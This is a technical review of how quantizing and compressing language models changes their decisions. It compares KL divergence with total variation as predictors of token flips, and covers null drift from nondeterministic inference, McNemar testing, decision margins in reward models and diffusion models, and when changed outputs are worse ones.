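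KL is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the reference model's distribution and measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Total variation is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL has no upper limit, and a few tokens to which the build assigns almost no probability can dominate it. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer total variation in *Accuracy is Not Enough*.

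Take two choices between two tokens:

| Reference model | Build | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0018 | 0.03 | changes |
| (0.90, 0.10) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.037 | 0.10 | stays |

For the close choice, the KL is 0.52 ln(0.52/0.49) + 0.48 ln(0.48/0.51) = 0.0309 − 0.0291 = 0.0018. The lopsided choice has a KL about 20 times as large and more than three times the total variation, but its top token stays the same. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half that token's lead in probability over the runner-up. This threshold is 0.02 for the close choice, which has a total variation of 0.03, and 0.40 for the lopsided choice, which has a total variation of 0.10.

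The distance between outputs at one position doesn't determine whether the decision there flips, but the average distance over many positions closely tracks how often decisions flip. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips across the combinations of model and quantization scheme they tested on MMLU.

To be comparable, the distance and the flips have to be measured on the same decisions. Qamar and colleagues report a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B whose accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. Only 4.84% of its answers flipped, yet the total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation over every possible next token at the end of the prompt, but scored answers by the likelihood of each complete option. Much of the probability that moved may have shifted between tokens that don't affect how the options rank. They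 also prove that grouping tokens into answers can lower total variation but never raise it.

### From a distance to a number of flips

Felicio measured distances and flips at the same positions for 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies covered nine kinds of change: plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, pruning by weight size, SparseGPT, Wanda, key-value cache quantization, layer removal, and random noise added to the weights. The test texts included school mathematics, MMLU questions and Wikipedia articles.

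Teacher forcing compares the reference and compressed models on the same text. In ordinary generation, one changed token gives the models different texts, so they no longer face the same decisions. To avoid this, the researcher either has the reference model write a continuation or takes an existing text. Both models then predict every token of that text from the same preceding words, even where the compressed model would have written something else. A flip here is any position where the models' most likely tokens differ. Counting flips measures how many separate decisions change, but not how those changes compound in free generation.

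The flip rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio of flip rate to average total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 0.04 therefore probably changes about 4.2% of token choices, with a likely range of 3.6% to 5.2%.

KL needs a square root first. Suppose two tokens have equal probability and compression shifts the gap between their logits by 0.1. The total variation is 0.025 and the KL is 0.00125. A shift of 0.2 doubles the total variation to 0.050 but quadruples the KL to 0.0050. KL is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so near that minimum it grows with the square of the error. For small errors, Felicio's approximations are

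$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)\big],$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits, $\Delta g$ is the change in the gap between the top two tokens, and $\rho$ is the density of positions where that gap is close to zero. The ½ in the flip rate is there because about half of all shifts widen the gap instead of closing it. Doubling the error doubles the flips and quadruples the KL, so flips grow as the square root of KL.

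A method that cuts KL by three quarters therefore only halves the flips. Felicio checked this on Gemma 3 models given quantization-aware training. Their KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary 4-bit rounding, and their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high, as the square-root relation predicts. The relation starts to deviate above about 0.25 nats and breaks down at 2-bit weights, where 94% to 100% of decisions flip.

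The number of flips that a given KL implies also depends on the text. Reports give KL averaged over all tokens, so a reader can take the square root of that average but can't average the square roots for each token. If every token in a 100-token text has a KL of 0.01, the average of the square roots is 0.1. If four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.02, so this second text should have about a fifth as many flips. Worked solutions in school mathematics resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence. Wikipedia articles spread it more evenly. Total variation grows in proportion to the error at every token, so averaging doesn't distort it in this way.

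The ratio of flips to the square root of KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so an average KL of 0.01 can mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions flipped. KL is still safe for ranking copies of one model on one text. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Within one model and text, ranking by KL put only 0.2% of these pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, KL misranked 10.8% of pairs and total variation misranked 1.3%.

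Flips and total variation are nearly equal because of the reference model's own distributions, and no theorem forces them to be. Felicio derives an upper limit on flips from the half-the-lead rule, but the typical copy reached only 16% of it. Felicio reproduced the measured ratios, with a median error of about 3%, by adding random noise to the reference logits equally in all directions. The ratio should therefore carry over to other methods whose errors look like such noise. Removing layers partly departs from this pattern. None of the nine families is low-rank truncation, so nobody knows whether the ratio holds there.

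### Where the predictions failed

Felicio registered two sets of predictions before generating the data to test them. The first set covered eight models from the main study on Python code, a new kind of text.

| Registered prediction for code | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
| Flips divided by total variation lie between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
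| Total variation per unit of per-token √KL lies between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| A formula predicts the KL conversion to within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every family of changes stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The permitted range for total variation was wide, but the measured ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The prediction that failed for every model was stricter than Felicio's original claim, and only 38% of the earlier combinations of model and text would have passed it. Even so, the failures were large, with one family's flip rate on code 43% away from the curve the others followed.

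The second set covered three new models and included builds that ran on real low-precision software, whereas the main study only simulated compression. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 such builds. But on code the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used one text to predict the flips on another, total variation had median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, depending on the model, against 34% to 53% for KL. Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%.

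FP8 remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers. This gap matters because FP8 was the most common precision that hosts declared in Parikh's survey of OpenRouter.

The ratio has a direct use in speculative decoding, where a draft model that needs less compute proposes tokens. Under greedy decoding, the full model keeps only the tokens it would have chosen itself. Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens in vLLM, a widely used serving engine. Predictions from total variation were off by 1.1% to 2.4% on average, while those from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and 18% to 22% on code.

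### Drift without compression

Two runs of the same weights can also produce different outputs, so a flip rate means little without a null comparison. This is the same measurement made on a change that shouldn't matter, such as rerunning the reference model, moving it to another GPU or switching serving engines. Some studies of refusals use an 8-bit build as the null comparison for more heavily compressed ones.

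These differences come from rounding in ordinary arithmetic. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small term rounds away. Adding the two small terms first gives 1.01. The order in which GPU software adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence as the main reason hosted models give varying answers under greedy decoding. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

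The test that Parikh cites, which produced 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs, comes from that post. All 1,000 completions agreed for the first 102 tokens. When the routines added numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes an optional mode that does this, which is still in beta and may be slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another serving engine, also varied under greedy decoding. Automated tests that expect one fixed output per prompt can therefore fail even when the model has not changed, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes.

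Such small differences can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A single BF16 score is therefore an unreliable baseline for a test that small.

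In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured null comparisons and compressed builds of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct side by side, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. A flip here is an answer whose score changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flips | Accuracy change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
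| Plain rerun | 163 | 168 | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| Older GPU model (A100) | 327 | 363 | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights | 577 | 549 | 4.45% | −0.11 | 0.21 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.63% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

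The null must be measured on the same test as the flip rate. The plain rerun flipped no answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but flipped 6.56% on MATH, where the model writes out a solution. A long answer gives rare token changes more chances to occur. Felicio found that running a 4-bit build on production software instead of the simulation changed the top token at 0.20% of positions, about as often as switching software did for the uncompressed model. The 0.20% figure comes from only 1,024 positions. If each token independently had that chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change.

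The null should also include whatever else the deployment changes, such as the GPUs. On MMLU-Pro, 8-bit weights flipped 2.50% of answers and the rerun flipped none, but moving the uncompressed model to the older GPUs flipped 1.52%.

### Testing whether accuracy really fell

The p-values in the table come from a version of McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947 for comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which model is better, so the test ignores them. If compression hasn't changed the underlying accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the probability of at least $b$ losses is

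$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}.$$

For the 40 losses and 38 gains in the earlier example, $p$ is about 0.45, so the drop of 0.2 points could easily be chance. With 78 flips, $p$ falls below the customary 0.05 only if there are at least 47 losses to 31 gains, a drop of 1.6 points. A test with 1,000 questions can therefore miss a real loss of one point, and a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate.

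Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions makes real losses even harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues calculate that this mistake makes the uncertainty about 2.2 times too large when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of answers flip.

They use the test to criticize Dutta and colleagues, who treated accuracy changes of up to 2% as negligible and flips of 5% or more as significant. In the table, FP8 weights and activations flipped almost as many answers as FP8 cache and attention. The losses and gains balanced in one build, while the other lost less than 2% accuracy, a drop that chance can't plausibly explain. The flip threshold also can't be the same for every test, because a plain rerun flips 0% of answers on one benchmark and 6.56% on another.

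This criticism applies to flips as a sign of lost accuracy, which Kübler and colleagues' test detects. The flip rate, read against its null, is still useful because it shows how many answers changed, including changes that cancel out, which McNemar's test can't detect. A user of the FP8 build would find about one answer in eleven scored differently from before, and an operator who needs to reproduce the old answers would have to know that.

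Pooling several benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them. The build with 8-bit weights passed the pooled test, but it had 17 losses and 4 gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the benchmark with the most significant drop, using a simulation to correct for picking the worst of six. For this build, that test gave a p-value of 0.014.

Since only flips are informative, an operator can save time by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the uncompressed model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its word choice and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. That removed nearly half the questions but kept 86% of the 4-bit build's flips.

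The test can also catch faults that have little to do with compression. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the reference model. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same file in another engine, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in vLLM.

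## Decision margins and which decisions flip

Compression mostly flips decisions that the reference model nearly made differently. The margin measures how close a decision was, and is the gap between the scores of the chosen option and the runner-up. Anyone with the reference model can compute margins before compression. Ranking decisions by margin predicts very well which ones are most likely to flip. Predicting how many will flip is harder, because that also depends on how compression changes the margins.

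### Margin against noise

Suppose compression changes a margin $m$ to $m + \varepsilon$. The error $\varepsilon$ combines the effects of a great many small rounding errors. The simplest guess is that it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $s$ for every decision. The decision flips when the error is negative and larger than the margin, which has probability

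$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. For a noise scale $s$ of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Margin | Margin in noise units ($m/s$) | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.13% |

The expected flip rate over a whole test is the average of these probabilities. If margins near zero are evenly spread with density $\rho$, the average is about $0.40\,\rho s$, which agrees with Felicio's approximation for small errors. About 98% of those flips come from margins below $2s$.

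Guaranteeing that a decision won't change requires an upper limit on the error, not just its typical size. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiseleva, 2026) gives the rule for image classifiers. If no logit moves by more than $\eta$, the top logit can fall by at most $\eta$ and any other can rise by at most $\eta$, so the decision can't change while the margin exceeds $2\eta$. With logits of 5.0 and 4.0 and a limit of 0.4, the worst case is 4.6 against 4.4, and the decision stays the same. With a limit of 0.6, the logits could become 4.4 and 4.6, which would flip the decision. Measuring $\eta$ on an input requires running both models, and it is then simpler to compare their answers. For inputs nobody has run, the limit has to come from a kind of proof that doesn't yet exist for large language models.

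### Reward models at 4 bits

The most thorough test of the Gaussian formula is on reward models, which score how good an answer is. Developers use them to train assistants and to pick the best of several answers, and both uses depend on which answer scores higher. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed eight reward models to 4 bits. Six came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two from the GRM family. The quantizers were GPTQ, plain rounding to INT4, and two non-uniform 4-bit formats, FP4 and NF4. They applied all four to the Skywork models and all but GPTQ to the GRM models, for a total of 30 combinations of model and quantizer.

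The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The margin is the difference between the two scores, and a flip is a pair that the build orders differently from its BF16 reference. Across the Skywork models, 1.1% to 12.3% of decisions flipped. These are the results for two of the quantizers:

| Skywork model | Flips, NF4 | Accuracy change, NF4 (points) | Flips, INT4 rounding | Accuracy change, INT4 (points) |
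|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83% | −2.08 | 12.33% | −4.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.99% | −0.03 | 7.04% | −1.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.58% | −0.97 | 6.20% | −3.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.38% | −0.90 | 3.02% | −0.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.24% | −0.44 | 2.28% | −0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.21% | −0.20 | 1.61% | −0.74 |

The NF4 build of Llama-3.2-1B got 60 pairs wrong that its reference got right, and 59 right that its reference got wrong, so its accuracy fell by 0.03 points even though 3.99% of its decisions changed.

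Nearly all the flips were in decisions with small reference margins. In every combination, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a reference margin below two noise units. The two lowest percentages are from GPTQ builds. Both are below the 98% expected from Gaussian noise with evenly spread margins, which suggests that GPTQ produces more large errors than a Gaussian distribution would.

Larger models flip fewer decisions, mainly because fewer of their decisions are close. Under NF4, the share of decisions with margins of at most two noise units fell from 24.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The noise shrank by only about a third, while the typical margin more than doubled. Shewale and colleagues measured these shares on a mixture of RewardBench and another set with wider margins, so a different test set would give different shares.

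A quantizer with lower output error, the usual standard of quality, can still flip more decisions. On Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ had about a third of the output error of plain INT4 rounding in the layers that Shewale and colleagues checked, but it flipped 9.18% of decisions, against 7.04% for rounding. GPTQ minimizes the error in each layer's output without accounting for which errors fall on close decisions.

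### How good the predictions are

The formula predicts the pattern of flip rates correctly but overestimates their size. Shewale and colleagues estimated $s$ on half the RewardBench pairs and predicted the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations. The predicted rate was 7.3% for the NF4 build of Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 3.8% observed, and 2.1% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 1.2% observed.

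They leave the gap unexplained. One possible explanation is the assumption that every decision gets noise of the same size. If clear choices receive larger errors than close ones, a single $s$ overstates the noise in the close choices, where it matters most. There is good evidence that the noise is uneven. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Different methods made their largest errors on largely the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. The size of the numbers in the uncompressed model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, helped predict which texts these were. Two decisions with the same margin can therefore have different risks of flipping.

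With generative judges, the formula sometimes errs in the other direction and predicts too few flips. A generative judge is an ordinary language model that reads two answers and names the better one, "A" or "B". Shewale and colleagues measured its margin as the gap between the logits for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of presentation. They tested three judges with two quantizers each, and the formula predicted too few flips in two of the six cases. The error was small in one case. In the other, INT4 rounding of Qwen2.5-3B flipped 37.6% of decisions against a predicted 23.6%, including many with margins of three to five noise units, where Gaussian noise would flip almost none.

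Within one build, dividing every margin by the same $s$ leaves their order unchanged, so the margins alone are enough to rank decisions by risk. If you pick one flipped and one unflipped RewardBench pair at random, the flipped one has the smaller margin 92.7% of the time.

Counting flips on a sample predicts the overall flip rate better than the formula does when the sample resembles the traffic. After calibration on 200 RewardBench pairs, the sample's flip rate differed from the rate on the remaining pairs by 0.99 points on average, and the formula's prediction was off by 2.35. The formula did better on unfamiliar data. When Shewale and colleagues used RewardBench to predict flips on a set of deliberately misleading answers, the RewardBench flip rate was off by 3.40 points and the formula by 0.59. A simple logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula, so the gain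 comes from using margins and depends little on the Gaussian shape.

### Choosing among 64 answers

Reward models often choose among many answers instead of two. Shewale and colleagues generated 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and had compressed and uncompressed reward models pick the best. The Llama-3.2-1B build with the 0.03-point accuracy change picked a different candidate from the uncompressed model on 50.3% of problems. Many of those were ties, which the software broke by position in the list. Without them, the figure was 34.5%. That is far above the 3.99% for pairs, probably because the second-best of 64 candidates usually scores close to the best.

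Most of these switches left the final answer unchanged, since many candidates reach the same result in different words. The answer changed on only 4.5% of problems. The build's choices were 0.8 points less accurate, but the interval runs from 1.7 points less accurate to 0.1 points more, so it is unclear from this test whether the build chose worse.

The pattern held for all six builds tested this way, with untied choices changing on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems and final answers on 2.6% to 9.6%. Ranking the builds by RewardBench flip rate matched their order by share of choices changed more closely than ranking them by accuracy loss did, though six builds are too few for a firm conclusion. For example, an INT4 build of a GRM model lost 28 times as much accuracy as the Llama-3.2-1B build but changed fewer choices, 22.1% against 34.5%.

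The harm from quantization was clearer when the wrong candidates were misleading. For 1,260 problems, Shewale and colleagues paired one correct solution with three wrong ones that a language model had written to be persuasive. The smallest Skywork model ranked a wrong solution first on 5.87% of problems in BF16, 10.48% under INT4 rounding and 6.98% under GPTQ. Across the four smaller Skywork models in this test, INT4 rounding turned 146 right choices wrong and 54 wrong choices right. The 8-billion-parameter model barely changed.

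Whether quantization made a model easier or harder to fool depended on both the model and the quantizer. NF4 made the Skywork models easier to fool, with 73 losses and 35 gains, but the GRM models harder to fool, with 13 losses and 41 gains. The increase in errors was no longer significant with a stronger adversary, where a larger model wrote the wrong solutions and the researchers kept only the most attractive ones. Their explanation is that many of those solutions already beat the correct one by a wide margin in BF16, so compression had little left to change.

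Losses can outnumber gains even when the noise doesn't favour wrong answers. Before INT4 rounding, the smallest model had made about 2,060 correct comparisons and 450 wrong ones within two noise units. Rounding flipped 16.1% of the correct ones and 30.7% of the wrong ones. Losses still outnumbered gains, 332 to 137, only because there were many more correct decisions to lose.

### Whether margins shrink

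The Gaussian formula assumes that compression leaves margins unchanged on average. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama dispute this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). As Khan and Tiwari (2026) report in *Sirius-Tiamat*, they propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly,

$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ usually below one, and that this fit predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

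Proportional shrinkage can't flip a decision by itself. If $c$ is 0.8 and $b$ is zero, a margin of 1.0 becomes 0.8 and the same option wins. Shrinkage matters because noise can reverse a smaller margin more easily. If noise of scale $s$ remains after the linear change, a decision with a positive margin $m$ flips with probability $\Phi(-(cm+b)/s)$. With the same $c$ and $b$, a margin of $2s$ shrinks to $1.6s$, and its chance of flipping rises from 2.3% to 5.5%. Both accounts imply that close calls flip first, but they differ in how quickly the risk falls as margins grow.

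Several measurements show smaller margins. *HiFA4* (2026) tested 4-bit attention arithmetic on two multiple-choice benchmarks and analyzed only the questions that every version answered correctly. Direct quantization still lowered the gap between the top two logits, even though this selection excludes correct answers that became wrong. Shewale and colleagues also found that margins shrank in reward models, by an amount that depended on the quantizer. For the smallest model on the misleading solutions, $c$ was about 0.59 under INT4 rounding and 0.91 under NF4.

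However, allowing for shrinkage didn't reliably improve the predictions. When Shewale and colleagues fitted $c$ and $b$ on half the data, the formula with shrinkage predicted the other half better than the noise-only formula in only 17 of 30 combinations. For the smallest model under INT4 rounding, where shrinkage was strongest, its prediction was worse. Rounding turned 171 right decisions wrong, while the noise-only formula predicted 216 and the formula with shrinkage predicted 268.

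Khan and Tiwari tested the linear account on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named options, and gives each option a probability. They measured margins as gaps in log-probability, fitted the line on half of 1,494 synthetic questions, and used it to predict flips on the other half.

| Change to Laya | Slope $c$ | Offset $b$ | Remaining noise | Observed flips | Predicted flips |
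|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 6-bit weights | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Top 4 layers deleted | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

Rounding left the slope close to one, but as the bits decreased, margins fell by a roughly constant amount and became noisier. Part of this drop may be a measurement artifact, because Khan and Tiwari stored probabilities to four decimals. This caps the margin at about 9.2, and noise can only lower a margin already at the cap.

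Shrinking margins without adding noise flips few decisions, as layer deletion shows. Removing the top eight of Laya's 28 layers cut margins to about a ninth but flipped only 2.4% of decisions, because the options mostly kept their order. The linear fit predicted almost five times as many flips. Total variation is also a poor predictor here. Rounding caused 0.92 flips per unit of total variation on questions like those in training, close to the ratio Felicio found for language models, but layer deletion caused only 0.07.

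Deleting six layers damaged Laya's probabilities more than its decisions. It changed 0.7% of decisions on the synthetic questions but raised the average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing all the logits by one fitted number, called a temperature, reduced the gap to 3.6% and needed no labelled data.

### How noise alone can narrow the gap

Some of the disagreement disappears when there are more than two options, because unbiased noise can then narrow the lead by itself. Suppose the top logit is 5.0, ten rivals are all at 4.0, and compression adds independent, zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each logit. Each rival still averages 4.0, but the highest of the ten averages about 4.77, so the average lead over the best rival drops from 1.0 to about 0.23.

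Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs Under Parallel Decoding*, found this effect in diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, often many at once. In one build of the model LLaDA, rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits shrank the gap between the top two logits by 26% but didn't change the logits' overall spread.

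Xu and colleagues model flips with the same zero-mean Gaussian formula, though they use it to rank choices by their risk of flipping, not to predict how often they flip. The gap between the top two options can therefore shrink even when the noise favours no option. Such noise doesn't explain the shrinkage in reward models, because each comparison there involves the same two answers before and after compression. Some quantizers do pull reward model scores closer together.

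The effect of the margin is especially easy to see in diffusion models. The software that runs such a model fills in a blank once the model gives a token at least 90% probability, which requires a logit lead of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, when there are two candidates. If no blank qualifies, the software fills in the one where the model is most confident. In one LLaDA build, these forced choices made up 16.5% of all choices but 97.1% of the token flips that reached the final text. Forced choices flipped 6.0% of the time, and the others 0.04%. Compression can also change which blank the software fills in first, an error that cannot occur in a model that writes from left to right.

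Narrower gaps slow decoding even where no decision flips. Fewer blanks reached the 90% threshold on each pass, so the compressed LLaDA needed up to 13% more passes per response. The compressed and uncompressed models ranked the same token first in 97.9% of the cases where only the uncompressed one would have filled in the blank. Applying a temperature before the threshold test recovered the lost speed without changing which token the model ranks first in a given state.

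### Inputs near the boundary

The same build can change few decisions on one kind of input and many on another, depending on how many decisions are close. Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit Laya changed 4.3% of decisions on questions like those in training and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The margin was below 1 for 4% of decisions on the first kind of question and 59% on the second. The benchmark questions were an extreme case, because the uncompressed model answered only 37% of them correctly.

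Kiseleva found the same concentration in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Rounding the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by 0.0029, from a reference of only 0.70, but changed 5.3% of decisions. Among the fifth of images with the smallest margins, 24.5% changed class. That fifth therefore accounted for about 92% of all flips, and only about 0.5% of the other images changed class.

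Other researchers apply the margin argument to text search, bias, refusals and agents:

- *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (Xiao and Cao, 2026) uses margins and noise to predict flips in systems that look for the stored items closest to a query.
- Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely as confident ones to change in tests of social bias.
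- *QuantiBias* (2026) attributes the survival of refusals to their wide margins, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) derives the Gaussian formula for refusals when the cache is compressed.
- *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) points out that a flip usually promotes the runner-up. In its tests of quantized agents, compression mostly multiplied mistakes that the original model already made occasionally, and only 0.18% were new.

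A test set can also miss changes that lie between its examples. Kiseleva rounded a small classifier of handwritten digits to 8 bits without changing its predicted label for any test image. But the boundaries between classes had moved slightly in places with no test images. On a grid of artificial inputs, 42.8% of the cells that lay on a boundary in at least one version did so in only one.

Such a shift matters when people act on the boundary's location. Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision, for example how much debt a rejected loan applicant would have to repay to be accepted. Good advice requires as little change as possible, so it tends to place the person just across the boundary, where the margin is small. If the operator computes the advice with the uncompressed model and then deploys a compressed one, the person may follow it and still be rejected.

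Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, measured how often the original and compressed models disagree about the outcome of a recommended change, using three standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending. On the income data, the models disagreed for 12.1% of recommended changes when the quantization method aimed only at accuracy. The smallest change that would satisfy the compressed model also required 16.2% more effort on average. Yahyati and colleagues then trained the compressed model to preserve the promised outcomes as well as accuracy. At similar accuracy and size, this lowered the disagreements to 6.1% and the extra effort to 7.1%. Both methods retrain the model while quantizing it, so the disagreements reflect changed training as well as rounding.

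A simpler precaution is to recommend a slightly larger change than the original model requires. Under the Gaussian formula, advice that clears the boundary by half a noise unit would fail about 31% of the time, and advice that clears it by two noise units about 2.3%. The larger change would take the applicant more effort.

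## When a changed output is a worse output

Flips mostly happen where the reference model scored two options almost equally, so the replacement answer may be just as good. This is the basis of the strongest objection to fidelity metrics such as flip rates and KL divergence, which is that users want good answers rather than identical ones, so drift doesn't harm them if average quality is unchanged. Migdał (2026) raises a version of this objection in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, noting that a quantized model may paraphrase an answer of the same quality, although a single different token can also be a logical error.

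### What the objection assumes

The argument has three premises:

1. Only the quality of an answer matters, not whether it matches an earlier one.
2. Improvements offset regressions, so average quality stays the same.
3. A better answer to one request makes up for a worse answer to another.

Together, the three premises imply the conclusion. Benchmarks can test one of them, whether improvements offset regressions in a particular build, but the other two depend on what people do with the outputs.

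All three are plausible for open-ended chat. Someone who asks for a packing list sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Many services also pick words at random, so even the reference model would write a different list next time. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) point out in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* that most open models come with recommended settings for random sampling, under which an uncompressed model's results vary by about 1% between runs. Even in chat, though, drift can cost money. The quantized GLM 5.2 endpoints that collectgarbage tested used 6% more tokens per problem.

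Regression tests compare new outputs with stored ones, so they flag changes even when quality hasn't dropped. If 78 of 1,000 answers change, someone has to read all 78 to find out that 38 are better. Tests that check a property of the output, such as whether a program runs, avoid most of this work.

Drift in cached outputs is tolerable when each one is used on its own, such as a stored answer to a common question, but not when people compare old outputs with new ones. Suppose a company labelled a million support tickets with the reference model and labels new tickets with a compressed build whose labels would differ from the reference model's 3% of the time. An apparent rise in billing complaints could then come from the switch, even if the new labels are just as accurate.

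In audited decisions such as loan approvals, correcting a mistake about one applicant doesn't make up for the compressed model wrongly rejecting another. The output also needs to stay the same, because an auditor who reruns a case needs to get the result the applicant received.

Any drift, even drift that improves answers, also weakens the case for relying on the developer's safety evaluation. A build that got better at chemistry might also give more useful help with making a weapon. A steady score on general questions is no substitute for repeating the safety tests.

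Helcig and colleagues define two standards for compressed models. A "task-lossless" build keeps its benchmark accuracy within the reference model's run-to-run variation, and such builds needed as few as 3.3 bits per weight. A "distribution-lossless" build has an average total variation of at most 0.01 from the reference model, and such builds needed 5 to 6 bits. Operators who need only good answers can therefore use much smaller files. Even a build that meets the stricter standard would probably differ from the reference model somewhere in most long answers.

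### Improvements against regressions

Whether improvements offset regressions depends on the direction of the changes. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the change in a benchmark score as

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the number of answers that change between right and wrong, and $f$ is the share of those changes that are improvements. The formula is just the $fV$ improvements minus the $(1-f)V$ regressions, divided by $N$.

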